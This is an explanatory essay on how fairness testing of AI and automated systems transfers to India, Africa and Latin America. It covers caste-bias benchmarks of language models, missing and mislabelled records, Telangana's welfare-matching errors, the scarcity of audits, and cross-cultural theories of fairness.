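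Segregation left many American neighbourhoods fairly uniform, so a postcode there is a fairly good guide to a resident's race. Many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, so a tester who used them to infer caste or class would often be wrong. A lender who refused everyone in a poor-looking postcode would also turn away some wealthy people.

Skin-tone scales transfer poorly to India. Fairness researchers often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Respondents in the India study said such scales had not been calibrated on the range of Indian skin tones. Skin tone is also only weakly linked to caste, so a system could perform equally well on light and dark skin and still treat Dalits worse.

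A more basic flaw of American name lists is that they link names to American categories. Such a list would probably label both Banerjee and Khan "Asian", which loses the difference an Indian tester needs. Sambasivan and colleagues also cite evidence that language software is worse at recognising non-Western names as names.

### Fairness attributes for health in Africa

*Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different set of attributes for developers of medical AI to consider in Africa. Some concern Africa's position relative to the West: colonial history, national income and country of origin. Others appear in fairness research everywhere but have a local meaning, including ethnicity, religion, language, gender, disability, skin tone and whether a patient lives in a town or a village.

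Race is the clearest example of a category whose meaning varies from place to place. In the United States it reflects the history of slavery and the inequalities that followed. Most Africans identify by nationality and ethnicity instead, and health questionnaires in Africa rarely ask about race. Asiedu and colleagues therefore warn that a model that works equally well for all races in the United States may not do so elsewhere, because the causes of unequal results may differ. They still consider race relevant in some cases, such as between Black and white South Africans.

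Skin tone matters more directly in medicine than in caste. Devices that shine light through the skin, such as the pulse oximeters that estimate blood oxygen, work less well on darker skin. Because skin tone itself causes the error, tests of these devices should measure it, whatever the patient's race or ethnicity.

Colonial history is the most unusual proposal. Europeans colonised every African country except Ethiopia and Liberia, and Asiedu and colleagues argue that the effects still influence which problems researchers study and who has the data and equipment to study them. For example, outside funders' requirements can take priority over local needs. But colonial history is hard to use as G. Almost everyone in Ghana shares the same national history, so a test within Ghana would have only one group. A comparison between Ghana and Britain would have two, but it couldn't separate the effects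 of colonial history from those of income, disease and hospital equipment. Colonial history is more useful as a reason to check how a project chose its problem and collected its data.

The later study *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Haykel and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 50 experts in health, policy and AI and surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. The experts spoke overwhelmingly of mistrust and often traced it to colonialism. The public was much more trusting, with about three-quarters of those surveyed saying they would probably trust a health intervention that used AI.

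Many respondents still had such worries. Two-thirds expected AI to empower rich countries at Africa's expense, and 45% saw some connection between AI and colonialism. In an experiment within the survey, the researchers described a project that collected health data and told respondents, at random, that either a local or an international organisation ran it. Of those told it was international, 56% rated privacy concerns as high or very high, compared with 46% of those told it was local. Ratings of exploitation and "data colonization" did not differ significantly. The result may not hold for Africans in general, since respondents had to read complex English very well, have finished secondary school and know something about AI, and more than half were under 30.

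The researchers also asked the clinicians among the experts to imagine a foreign diagnostic tool with several known weaknesses. Nine said that its poor performance on African Americans would influence their decision most, because they considered their own patients demographically and genetically similar. This complicates the warning about American race categories but doesn't contradict it. A doctor in Accra has reason to worry if a tool performs badly on African Americans, but can't conclude from good results for that group that it works in Accra.

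### Early tests of language models

Researchers have run many tests for caste and religious bias in language models, partly because they can use questions about invented people and don't need access to real records, such as a bank's.

Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked it to mention the characters' caste. Some prompts gave the model no record of its earlier stories, while others encouraged variety to different degrees by showing it those stories and asking for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers then read every story, identified the characters' religion or legal caste category, and compared the results with official population figures.

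With the plain prompt, the model heavily overrepresented General castes. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, a large northern state, their share was 54 percentage points higher than in the population. The smallest excess was 34 points, in Odisha. Asking for "another" or "a different" story had inconsistent effects. In Rajasthan and Odisha, a request for another birth story pushed General castes below their population share, while in Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu they stayed above it. Hindu characters dominated in most states whatever the prompt.

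Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a model turns a modest majority in its training data into near-total dominance in its output. They note that Muslims make up 14% of Indians and that plenty of text by and about them exists online, yet they barely appeared in the output. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers had to guess what the training data contained.

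The wedding stories show how a model can appear progressive by accident. GPT-4 Turbo married people across caste lines far more often than Indians really do. If a model simply picks each partner's caste at random, the expected share of mixed couples is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of group i. With three groups at 30%, 50% and 20%, that gives 62%. The observed rates largely fitted this formula, so the model may have been filling in caste labels independently, with no sense of how rare and contentious such marriages are.

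*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covered far more identities: 24 castes, 12 religions, 30 regional groups and 19 tribes. It put pairs of these identities into some 20,000 invented scenarios and tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one task, a model reads two versions of an event that differ only in the person's identity and is asked to pick the more plausible one, though the right response is to decline. When the event was a crime, the models picked the version with a Dalit nearly 70% of the time and the version with a Brahmin less than 35%.

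Nawale and colleagues also measured how often models linked a group with its stereotype. The average was above 50%, and they set the chance level at 33%. That baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to pick one group, pick the other or decline. A model that never declined and guessed at random would score 50%, so the average alone is weak evidence of prejudice. Models linked Dalits with their stereotypes about 72% of the time and Brahmins with theirs about 40%, a difference that is harder to explain by random guessing.

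In *IndiCASA*, G S, S and colleagues (2025) had models fill in blanks in sentences, such as who "lived in a luxurious mansion". They built a dataset of 2,575 sentences on caste, religion, gender, disability and social class, and trained a separate program on it to sort the answers into stereotypes and their opposites. A model scores 0 if it produces both equally often and 100 if it produces only one kind. All seven small models they tested leaned towards stereotypes in most categories, with disability usually among the worst and religion among the mildest. Individual scores may be unreliable because the paper gives conflicting ones. For example, Google's Gemma 3 1B has a caste score of 5.3 in the results table but 17.1 in the discussion.

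The best-known test was by a journalist, Christopher (2025), whose *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*, the Italian edition of an MIT Technology Review investigation, reported caste bias in both ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta* reports that GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer for about three-quarters of 105 test sentences. The model tended to link words such as "dirty" and "stupid" with Dalits and "educated" with Brahmins. *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think* reports that three of Sora's first ten images for the prompt "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Ten images are too few to establish a rate, but this kind of error is alarming.

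The investigation also described a Dalit academic named Singha, who asked ChatGPT to polish a fellowship application. It changed his surname to Sharma, which is common among privileged castes. In an extract published by The Living Library, he says this "reaffirms who is normal or fit to write an academic cover letter". *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, reports a similar pattern in a larger test of ChatGPT-5. Over thousands of prompts, surnames such as Sharma, Iyer and Mehta came up most often for engineers, professors and heads of laboratories.

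### What newer tests find

Tests published in 2026 suggest that models' handling of caste has improved more when a prompt names the caste than when it only implies it. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compared ambiguous questions that name a person's group with ones that signal it through characteristics, using a scale on which 0 means no lean towards the stereotype. With indirect signals, openly downloadable models averaged 0.60 on caste, their highest score for any category. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the passage contained the answer, the caste scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, so models relied on caste mostly when the passage left the answer open.

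Pandey and Chhetri (2026) found a related gap in Nepal, which also has a caste system. They wrote more than 2,400 pairs of sentences about Nepali society and tested seven models, most of them from 2024. When they asked how far a model agreed with each sentence, it favoured the stereotyped one in roughly 40% of pairs. When the models completed sentences freely, about 75% of the completions were stereotyped, so an audit that measured only agreement would have missed much of the stereotyping.

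Instructing a language model to be fair does not necessarily remove caste bias. *Sima AIunty* (2026) tested models as matchmakers, asking them to judge potential spouses from the viewpoint of a traditional family of a given caste. Some favouritism is unsurprising in that role, but the models' judgments still differed by caste when the prompt told them to ignore it. In Meta's Llama, the instruction reduced the preference for partners of the same caste, but the model still rated nearer castes above more distant ones.

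The largest recent test concerns money. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, wrote 39,150 prompts in English and in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In each one, an Indian technology worker asks what salary, pay rise or fee to expect. Everything stays the same except one identity, such as a caste or religion. The measure is the difference between two answers, divided by their average:

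gap = |Sₐ − S_b| ÷ [(Sₐ + S_b) ÷ 2] × 100

If a model advises one person to ask for 1.1 million rupees and an otherwise identical person to ask for 0.9 million, the gap is 20%. The average gap across nine models was 20.2%. For most models, the largest gaps were between city and village, which tests built around American race and gender categories would not detect.

A large gap doesn't by itself show that a model disfavours Dalits. The formula ignores which answer was higher, so random variation also increases it. Nair and colleagues therefore checked how consistently each model ranked the identities. They used Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. They also rephrased the questions and measured how closely the new rankings matched the old, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. These are some of the results for caste in English:

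| Model | Average gap between castes | Consistency of ranking (W) | Match after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38.3% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Sarvam 105B, developed in India, had the largest gaps, but its ranking of castes changed almost completely when the question was rephrased, so its advice seems more erratic than prejudiced. Claude Opus 4.7 had gaps a third as large, but it favored the same castes more often, which could do more lasting harm to a particular group. Its consistency was still low, with a W of 0.27. The study's most consistent evidence of disadvantage was that several models repeatedly suggested lower sums to people who mentioned an intellectual disability.

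One way to separate bias from noise is to reword test items without changing their social meaning and see how much the results change. *Lost in Translation* (2026), whose stereotype items include caste, did this with 100 reworded English items. It concludes that the results do not support calling any model fair or unfair in a given language.

Developers have since released newer versions of several models in these studies, so the exact scores will soon be out of date. RupeeBias states each identity explicitly. Since *ImplicitBBQ* found more bias when caste was only implied, a version of RupeeBias that used surnames might produce a clearer ranking of castes.

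### Measuring caste without exposing people

Tests that use invented people don't show what happens to real applicants. To check whether a lender refuses qualified Dalits, a tester needs to know which applicants are Dalits, so someone has to record or guess their caste. Both can expose applicants to the discrimination the test is meant to detect. For example, an employer who obtained the records could use them to screen people out.

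Refusing to collect the information can also hide bias. Without data on caste, a lender can truthfully say that nobody has found caste bias in its system, even if the system is biased. Respondents in the India study said that public statistics on jobs, education, migration and imprisonment often lack a breakdown by group, and the study cites research that attributes this to limited political will to collect and share data on caste and religion.

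Guessing from surnames avoids asking anyone, but it blurs the result. Suppose a share q of the people whom the tester labels as Dalits really are Dalits, and a share r of those labelled as non-Dalits really are not. If the lender treats mislabelled people like everyone else in their true group, then

measured gap = (q + r − 1) × true gap

With q = 0.7 and r = 0.9, a true gap of 20 percentage points in approvals would look like 12. If the lender's system itself reacts to surnames, the surname test may instead exaggerate the gap between the castes, because Dalits with Brahmin-sounding names will do better than other Dalits. A list that matched surnames with castes accurately enough to solve the problem would also make it easier to discriminate.

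Voluntary disclosure seems the least bad way to audit real decisions. Loan applicants could tell an outside auditor their caste, and the lender would never see their answers. The people with the most to fear would probably be the least willing to answer, so the auditor could still miss the worst cases. Testing a system with invented applicants is safer and can show whether it reacts to caste, but not how many real people it has refused.

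### Groups within groups

Any label broad enough to be practical will hide differences within the group. Suppose a lender approves 50% of other applicants and 45% of Dalits. The ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths threshold. But if half the Dalit applicants come from a caste with a 60% approval rate and half from one with a 30% rate, the second caste's ratio is 0.6, which fails.

Africa has more than 3,000 ethnic groups and 2,000 languages, so an average for "Africans" could hide many differences among them. Asiedu and colleagues therefore warn against one-size-fits-all models, because a system that works in one African country may fail in another.

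Tests of language models have the same weakness. Nawale and colleagues included 19 of India's more than 730 officially recognised tribes. They also treated "Dalit" and "Chamar" as separate identities, although Chamars are one of the largest Dalit castes. In Nepal, Pandey and Chhetri classified stereotypes about Bahuns, who are hill Brahmins, as "race" bias and discrimination against Dalits as "sociocultural" bias, which scores the top and bottom of one caste hierarchy separately. Models can blur groups too. When GPT-4 Turbo's stories became more diverse, many described their characters only as "Tribal" without naming a tribe, so counting those stories as better representation would raise the model's score for using a stereotype.

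Splitting every group as finely as possible is a poor solution because small groups give unreliable results. With 1,000 Dalit applicants, the margin of error on their approval rate is about 3 percentage points. If they are divided equally among 20 castes, the margin rises to about 14 points for each caste. Those 20 castes also make 190 pairs. If a tester compares every pair with a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, about ten pairs will look unequal even if the lender treats all the castes alike.

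How finely to divide groups depends on how the system could do harm. The four legal categories may be enough to check whether a university fills its reserved places, but they would be much too coarse for a village lender whose staff know everyone's jati, and irrelevant to a pulse oximeter. Gender can also matter within a caste, as it did for the Dalit women who avoided the toilet because of their employer's cameras. Neither *RupeeBias* nor *FairI Tales* tested such combinations.

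## Whether the records describe the people: missing data, doubtful labels and audits

Once suitable groups have been chosen, testing for fairness still requires records of the people in them. The usual formulas treat each record as one person and each label, such as "repaid" or "reoffended", as true. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that researchers assume so routinely that records match people that they rarely mention it. The experts they interviewed in India described many ways in which records fail to match people.

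### Missing people, shared phones and borrowed names

Some people have no record at all. When Sambasivan and colleagues wrote in 2021, the Indians who were offline were mainly women, rural people and Adivasis. Many of the experts said that the country's mandatory contact-tracing app for covid-19 therefore missed hundreds of millions of people. Large gaps in access remain. Only 40% of adults in South Asia own a smartphone, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone ownership is widespread. Why is digital inclusion still lagging?*. GSMA, the mobile operators' industry body, reports in *810 million women still not using mobile internet* that women there are 25% less likely than men to use mobile internet.

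Other records mix several people together. Where few people use email, apps often identify a customer by phone number. Suppose a husband and wife share a phone and the SIM card is in his name. A lending app that reads the phone's messages and call history will build one profile, labelled male, from both people's activity. If she runs a small business and pays her suppliers on time, her payments will raise his credit score and she will still have no score of her own. If he also has a second SIM card, the lender may count him as two customers, and in a fairness test that compares men with women, this household would then appear as two men and no women.

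In low- and middle-income countries, 23% of phone owners have a SIM card in someone else's name, according to LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary of World Bank survey results.

Household surveys can misrepresent women even when they contain one record for each person. Interviewers often speak to the head of the household, usually a man, who answers for the women, and they record his answers as the women's own.

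Labels can be wrong too. One of the experts had studied women who borrowed in the names of male relatives, because they expected lenders to score women lower, and then repaid the loans. Suppose a lender's files show 800 loans to men, of which 640 were repaid, and 200 loans to women, of which 160 were repaid. Both groups seem to repay 80% of their loans. But if women took 200 of the "men's" loans and repaid 190 of them, the true rates are 75% for men and 87.5% for women. A lender that relied on its files would treat women as riskier than they are, and a fairness test on the same files would not reveal the error.

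Some labels record what a developer or a user believes. Popular Indian lending apps treated phoning one's parents every day, having more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games as signs of good credit. Many of the experts thought the developers had imagined middle-class men as their customers, although studies of small loans find that women repay at high rates. Safety apps marked areas as dangerous based on reports from middle-class users, who tended to flag Dalit, Muslim and slum areas. A model trained on those reports would learn where such users feel afraid, and police who relied on it might patrol those areas more heavily.

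### Equal treatment of the people on file

Missing records can hide a large inequality from an otherwise correct test. In a town where 1,000 men and 1,000 women want a loan, a lender might have usable records for 900 of the men and 300 of the women, and approve half of each recorded group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who wants a loan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with usable records | 900 | 300 |
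| People approved | 450 | 150 |
| Approval rate among people with records | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate among everyone | 45% | 15% |

On the lender's records, demographic parity holds perfectly. Among all the people who want a loan, women are a third as likely as men to get one. The general rule is

share of a group served = share with usable records × approval rate among those with records

so equal approval rates preserve whatever inequality the records began with. The lender could not fix this by being more generous to the women it knows about. If it approved all 300 of them, 30% of women would get loans, compared with 45% of men, a ratio of 0.67 that still falls below the four-fifths threshold.

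Switching to equalised odds would not help, because the 700 women without records have neither a decision nor an outcome to put into the formula. Those women can't borrow, even though the lender never refused them. A tester has to use another source, such as a household survey, to find out how many people want loans and who they are.

### When a computer decides who is who

Governments face the reverse problem when they hold many records on each person and try to join them. Telangana, a state in southern India with more than 30 million people, uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare. It searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a claimant is too well off, such as owning a car. Because names and addresses vary between databases, the system has to estimate which entries belong to the same person, a process called *entity resolution*.

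In the usual process, as Amnesty International (2024) explains it, the software first cleans the data and sets aside pairs of records that clearly don't match. It then scores each remaining pair for similarity, using details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as matches and groups matching records into one profile. A low threshold attaches strangers' property to poor families, while a high one misses people who do own a car. Amnesty International argues that a state which bought the system to save money has a reason to prefer wrongly attaching property.

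An Al Jazeera investigation, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), describes how such a mistake affected one family. Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, shares three rooms with 12 relatives. The system had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The family lost the right to buy rice at one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40. With help from a local charity, Bee traced the car to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then said her family earned too much, which the investigation found was untrue.

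How often this happens is uncertain. The state said that it attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check in person about 1.9 million food cards that the state had cancelled since 2016. By July they had dealt with 205,734 of the 491,899 requests they received and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

The true rate of wrongful cancellations could be higher or lower than 7.5%, which the investigation treats as a minimum. Families who knew they were eligible had more reason to ask for a check, which would push the figure up. Others may never have heard about the checks, and some officials may have repeated the original mistake, as they did with Bee, which would push it down. Even so, the state's own staff later agreed that more than 15,000 families who had lost food aid were eligible for it.

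South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* quotes a defender of the system, who said that its "efficiency rate" had improved from 84% and that staff check overlooked applicants individually. The defender also said that Al Jazeera had highlighted only one wrongly excluded applicant, but the journalists had visited three families and confirmed the error in each case.

A label can be wrong about something as basic as whether a person is alive. In the northern state of Haryana, a database of families wrongly listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) includes the case in a survey of digital exclusion from welfare.

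### How few systems anyone has audited

An audit can catch faults like these by comparing a system's data and decisions with what happened to people. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for independent audits of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in a decade, or 10 to 15 under their strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain, by contrast, had 524 firms selling some form of AI checking in 2024.

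Most published audits come from a few countries. In Argentina, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found contaminated training data in a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the province of Salta. Court-ordered examinations in Buenos Aires found that a facial recognition system meant only for fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list. Three Indian studies found that commercial face and speech recognition services performed much worse on Indian users than on Western benchmarks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no full published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

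Their total is hard to check because the paper names fewer than ten published audits that clearly fit its own definition. It also leaves out journalism and lighter reviews, including a Chilean university's assessments of more than a dozen public systems. But even if the count were doubled, most of the known systems would still be without an audit.

Both authors work for Eticas, an organisation that carries out such audits, and much of their evidence comes from its own work. They report four recurring faults:

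- developers choose a target because it is easy to predict, even if it is not the harm they want to prevent
- impressive performance figures mean much less once one considers how rare the outcome is
- systems score kinds of people who were missing from the training data
- bias remains after developers remove details such as ethnicity

### A model that scored 3.9 million children

All four faults appeared in a model that a Latin American government used to find children whose rights were at risk. Eticas audited the model in 2019 and 2020 and delivered a report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned the report never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings without naming the country.

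The model used 280 variables from seven official sources to score 3.9 million children. Each month, local childhood offices in pilot areas received a list of the children with the top 5% of scores. The developers considered five outcomes for the model to predict and chose the one it predicted best, which was entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because their cases don't reach the agency, a judge decides otherwise or there are no places. The model therefore gave high scores to children who resembled the agency's past cases, and could easily miss the kinds of children the agency had always overlooked.

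The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children whose records had no information about their parents, out of both training and testing, but the system still scored them every month. It also rated children who were citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suspect that migrants were underrepresented because many had no national identity number, so a low score might reflect missing paperwork.

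The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status. Indigenous children still received higher predicted risk than other children, with a ratio of 1.0 to 0.78, presumably because other variables acted as proxies. Leaving out indigenous status mainly made this gap harder to monitor. The ratio compares only predictions, so it doesn't show how much of the gap matched a real difference in risk.

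Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the model in practice acted as a poverty detector. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell, and children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk score. The conclusion is plausible, but poverty may also make family separation more likely, and the paper does not report how strongly income affected the scores. Outsiders cannot check this because the audit has not been published.

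### What a score of 0.94 leaves out

The child-welfare model's headline result was an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.94 out of 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen child who does not. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC isn't the share of correct decisions, though many people would read 0.94 as "94% accurate".

Only about 3 children in 1,000 had the outcome. At the cut-off the system used, it detected 73% of them. For every 100,000 children, that works out as follows:

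| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The model misses 81 of the 300 children who have the outcome it is meant to predict. Of the 5,000 children it flags, only 219, or 4.4%, have that outcome, so about 22 of every 23 alerts are false. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the model is right about 95.1% of children, while a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.7%.

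Nearly all the alerts are false mainly because the outcome is rare. If 30% of children had the outcome and the model kept the same detection and false alarm rates, 87% of its alerts would be correct. Strictly speaking, rarity doesn't change the AUC, though Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it inflates it. The AUC can therefore look excellent even when nearly all the alerts are false.

Whether 4.4% is good enough depends on what follows an alert. A flagged child is about 15 times as likely as the average child to have the outcome, which could justify a friendly visit or an offer of help but is far too weak to justify removing a child from home. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry more about the children the model does not flag, because a caseworker who believes it is 94% accurate may stop looking for them. They recommend telling users the detection rate instead of the accuracy.

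### False alarms in a Brazilian hospital

The only audit of this kind that Eticas has published in full concerns Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank, which commissioned the audit, says the developers took part voluntarily. The developers supplied 2,874 records from one hospital.

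The Inter-American Development Bank's full report, *Robô Laura* (2021), allows a closer check than was possible in the child-welfare case. Among adult patients, the system flagged 398 of the 421 who died and 420 who went home. The seven patients under 18 are left out here because they were too few to test. An earlier study of Laura's data had reported a very high AUC of 0.961, yet here too there were many false alarms, about half of all alerts. A hospital may reasonably accept this to miss few deaths, and the developers had set the system to err on the side of caution.

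The label is also a problem, because Laura is supposed to predict deterioration but its records show only death or discharge. If a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, the patient goes home and the alert counts as false. Better care would make the system look less accurate. If staff responded more successfully to alerts about women, the system would look less accurate for women even if the model treated both sexes alike.

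Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that Laura underestimates risk most often for younger women, but this finding rests on very few deaths. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system missed one of the 12 women who died and one of the 20 men. If it had caught that one woman, its miss rate for young women would have been zero, the lowest of any group.

Their other evidence is that 11 of 28 alerts about young women were followed by death, compared with 19 of 28 about young men. But this means a larger share of the alerts about women were false alarms, which is closer to overestimating their risk. The gap can also be explained without bias, because fewer of the young women died (5.5%, compared with 14% of the young men). The false positive rates were similar, at 8.3% for women and 7.3% for men. Even if the system had made errors at the same rates for both sexes, only about 43% of its alerts about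 young women would have been followed by death. Chouldechova identified this conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates.

The published audit is still more useful than the suppressed audit of the system that scored millions of children, because readers can recalculate its results and dispute its conclusions.

### Whether money is what is missing

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce mainly because of a lack of funding, not a lack of capacity. They say that skilled auditors appear once someone pays for their work, but nobody with power over these systems currently has to pay. They estimate that roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI in development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want funders to require evaluation, pay for it within each project's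 budget and, before the results are known, secure the right to publish them.

Their own experience partly supports the argument. A development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to fund each project they describe. These included 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, where teams willingly shared code and data. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields, the assessors recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before release, both easy to do at an early stage. But teams received no certificate, contract or extra funding for following such advice.

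They also point to medicine, where journal editors made registration of clinical trials a condition of publication in 2005. Registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. A powerful institution can change what a whole field does by imposing such a condition.

Funding seems necessary for more audits, but access and enforcement matter too. Amnesty International had staff and a year to work on Samagra Vedika, but still failed because it could not get access. New York City made yearly bias audits of hiring software mandatory, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves describe weak state institutions as "the binding constraint" on whether AI systems do any good, since a landslide warning is useless if nobody can take it to the village.

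The authors also have an interest in the answer. Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits and a non-profit arm that published the paper, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They disclose all this and may still be right, but a proposal to make funders buy audits needs support from people who don't sell them.

### Faults that rich countries share

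These are largely ordinary data faults with no special connection to the Global South. American arrest records are a doubtful measure of crime, and people in any country could choose a convenient prediction target or misread an AUC. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that the North only partly has good data, capable regulators and routes of appeal, and call its difference from the South "one of degree". Amnesty International says that outside audits have almost always failed where a private company owned the technology.

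Differences in how much data is missing can still change the result of a test. If a lender has records for 98% of men and 94% of women and approves half of the people on record in each group, women's chance of a loan is 96% of men's. In the earlier example, with records for 90% of men and 30% of women, it is 33%. A tester who ignored people without records would underestimate the inequality slightly in the first case and greatly in the second.

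Errors last longer when people have weak *recourse*, meaning little ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. By January 2024, Bee had gone without her subsidised food for more than seven years. Sambasivan and colleagues heard that automated systems had removed the local officials and front-line workers who used to help poor people sort out such problems. One respondent said that when a central server stops a payment, people "don't know who to go to to fix the problem". Telangana's government replied to Al Jazeera that the old checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That may be true, and would be a reason to supervise officials, but people still need someone who can correct mistakes.

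Telangana now plans to put each resident's welfare profile on a single card and eliminate "human interface" from welfare, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026). Two campaign groups have asked the state to audit Samagra Vedika, restore aid to people wrongly removed from welfare and guarantee that a person reviews each case before it refuses a benefit.

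Auditors in India have also struggled to get access. Telangana refused requests for Samagra Vedika's source code and data formats, saying the company had rights over them. The law allows disclosure of trade secrets when the public interest is strong enough, but Amnesty International found that officials had not considered this exception. Its researchers then planned to run invented records through EntityMatch, the commercial product the system is based on, to see which ones it wrongly joined, but the software cost too much.

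Access to code is one way to find out whether a system harms people, but there are others. A court order made the examinations in Buenos Aires possible, and a judge then declared the facial recognition system unconstitutional. LibTech India, a research group, studied tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural employment scheme and documented delays and rejections, broken down by caste. The payment records were enough because they included each worker's caste category and what happened to their wages.

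## Whether fairness means the same thing across cultures

An auditor in Hyderabad with accurate records and a sensible list of castes might still not know which result to call fair. A constitutional lawyer, an anti-caste campaigner and a village elder might each want a different result. They might disagree about what fairness means, or only about what it requires.

### One concept and several conceptions

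In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls separated the *concept* of justice from the *conceptions* people have of it. People share the concept if they agree that institutions should not make arbitrary distinctions between people and should strike a proper balance between their competing claims. A conception also specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes three children quarrelling over a flute. All three accept that it should go to the child with the best claim. Anne bases her claim on being the only one who can play it, Bob on being so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla on having made it. Sen thinks each has a serious argument and that impartial people could go on disagreeing about who should get the flute.

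A fairness metric is roughly part of a conception of fairness, a particular view of what fairness requires. In lending, a tester who requires demographic parity regards any difference in approval rates between groups as arbitrary, while one who requires equal opportunity objects only if the rates differ among people who would repay. Borrowers in Nairobi and Chicago could therefore share one concept of fairness but want different tests because they disagree about which differences are arbitrary.

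### Universalism, relativism and a middle view

*Universalists* hold that some standards of fairness apply to everyone, including people in societies that reject those standards. They can use different tests in different places. Under a universal rule against refusing people loans because of their birth, a tester would compare how lenders treat different castes in Bihar and different races in Ohio.

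*Relativism* can mean that societies differ deeply in what people consider fair, or that what is fair in a society depends on that society's own standards. The first is a claim about beliefs, which experiments and surveys can test. The second is a moral claim, and it doesn't follow from the first. Even if most people in a village believe a lender should refuse Dalits, the refusals may be unjust. Agreement across societies doesn't prove that a practice is right either, since many societies accepted slavery for centuries.

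Barcomb and colleagues lean towards relativism when they call fairness a "cultural construct" that people sometimes interpret in irreconcilable ways. But they also object to imposing individualistic frameworks on collectivist societies, and to poor conditions for the workers who label data. Both objections seem to rest on standards they would apply to any company, wherever it was based. A consistent moral relativist would have trouble criticising a company whose own society approved of what it did.

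A middle view is that societies share a core of fairness and work out the details locally. The American philosopher Michael Walzer called the shared part "thin" morality and the local versions "thick". The core might require a lender to hear complaints and to ignore traits irrelevant to the loan. Each society would decide which traits are irrelevant, who hears the complaints, and whether lenders should make up for past exclusion. This view is useful to an evaluator only if the core is specific enough that some systems would violate it.

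### How children share

Some of the best evidence on whether people across cultures share some beliefs about fairness comes from children, because researchers can watch them learn local norms as they grow up. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept or reject an offer of treats for both. If that child rejected it, neither got anything. Some offers gave each child one treat. Others gave the deciding child one and the other child four, or the reverse.

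In all seven societies, children learned to reject offers that left them with less than the other child. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, and by about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. In the United States, Canada and Uganda, older children also rejected offers that gave them more than the other child, but those in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal did not.

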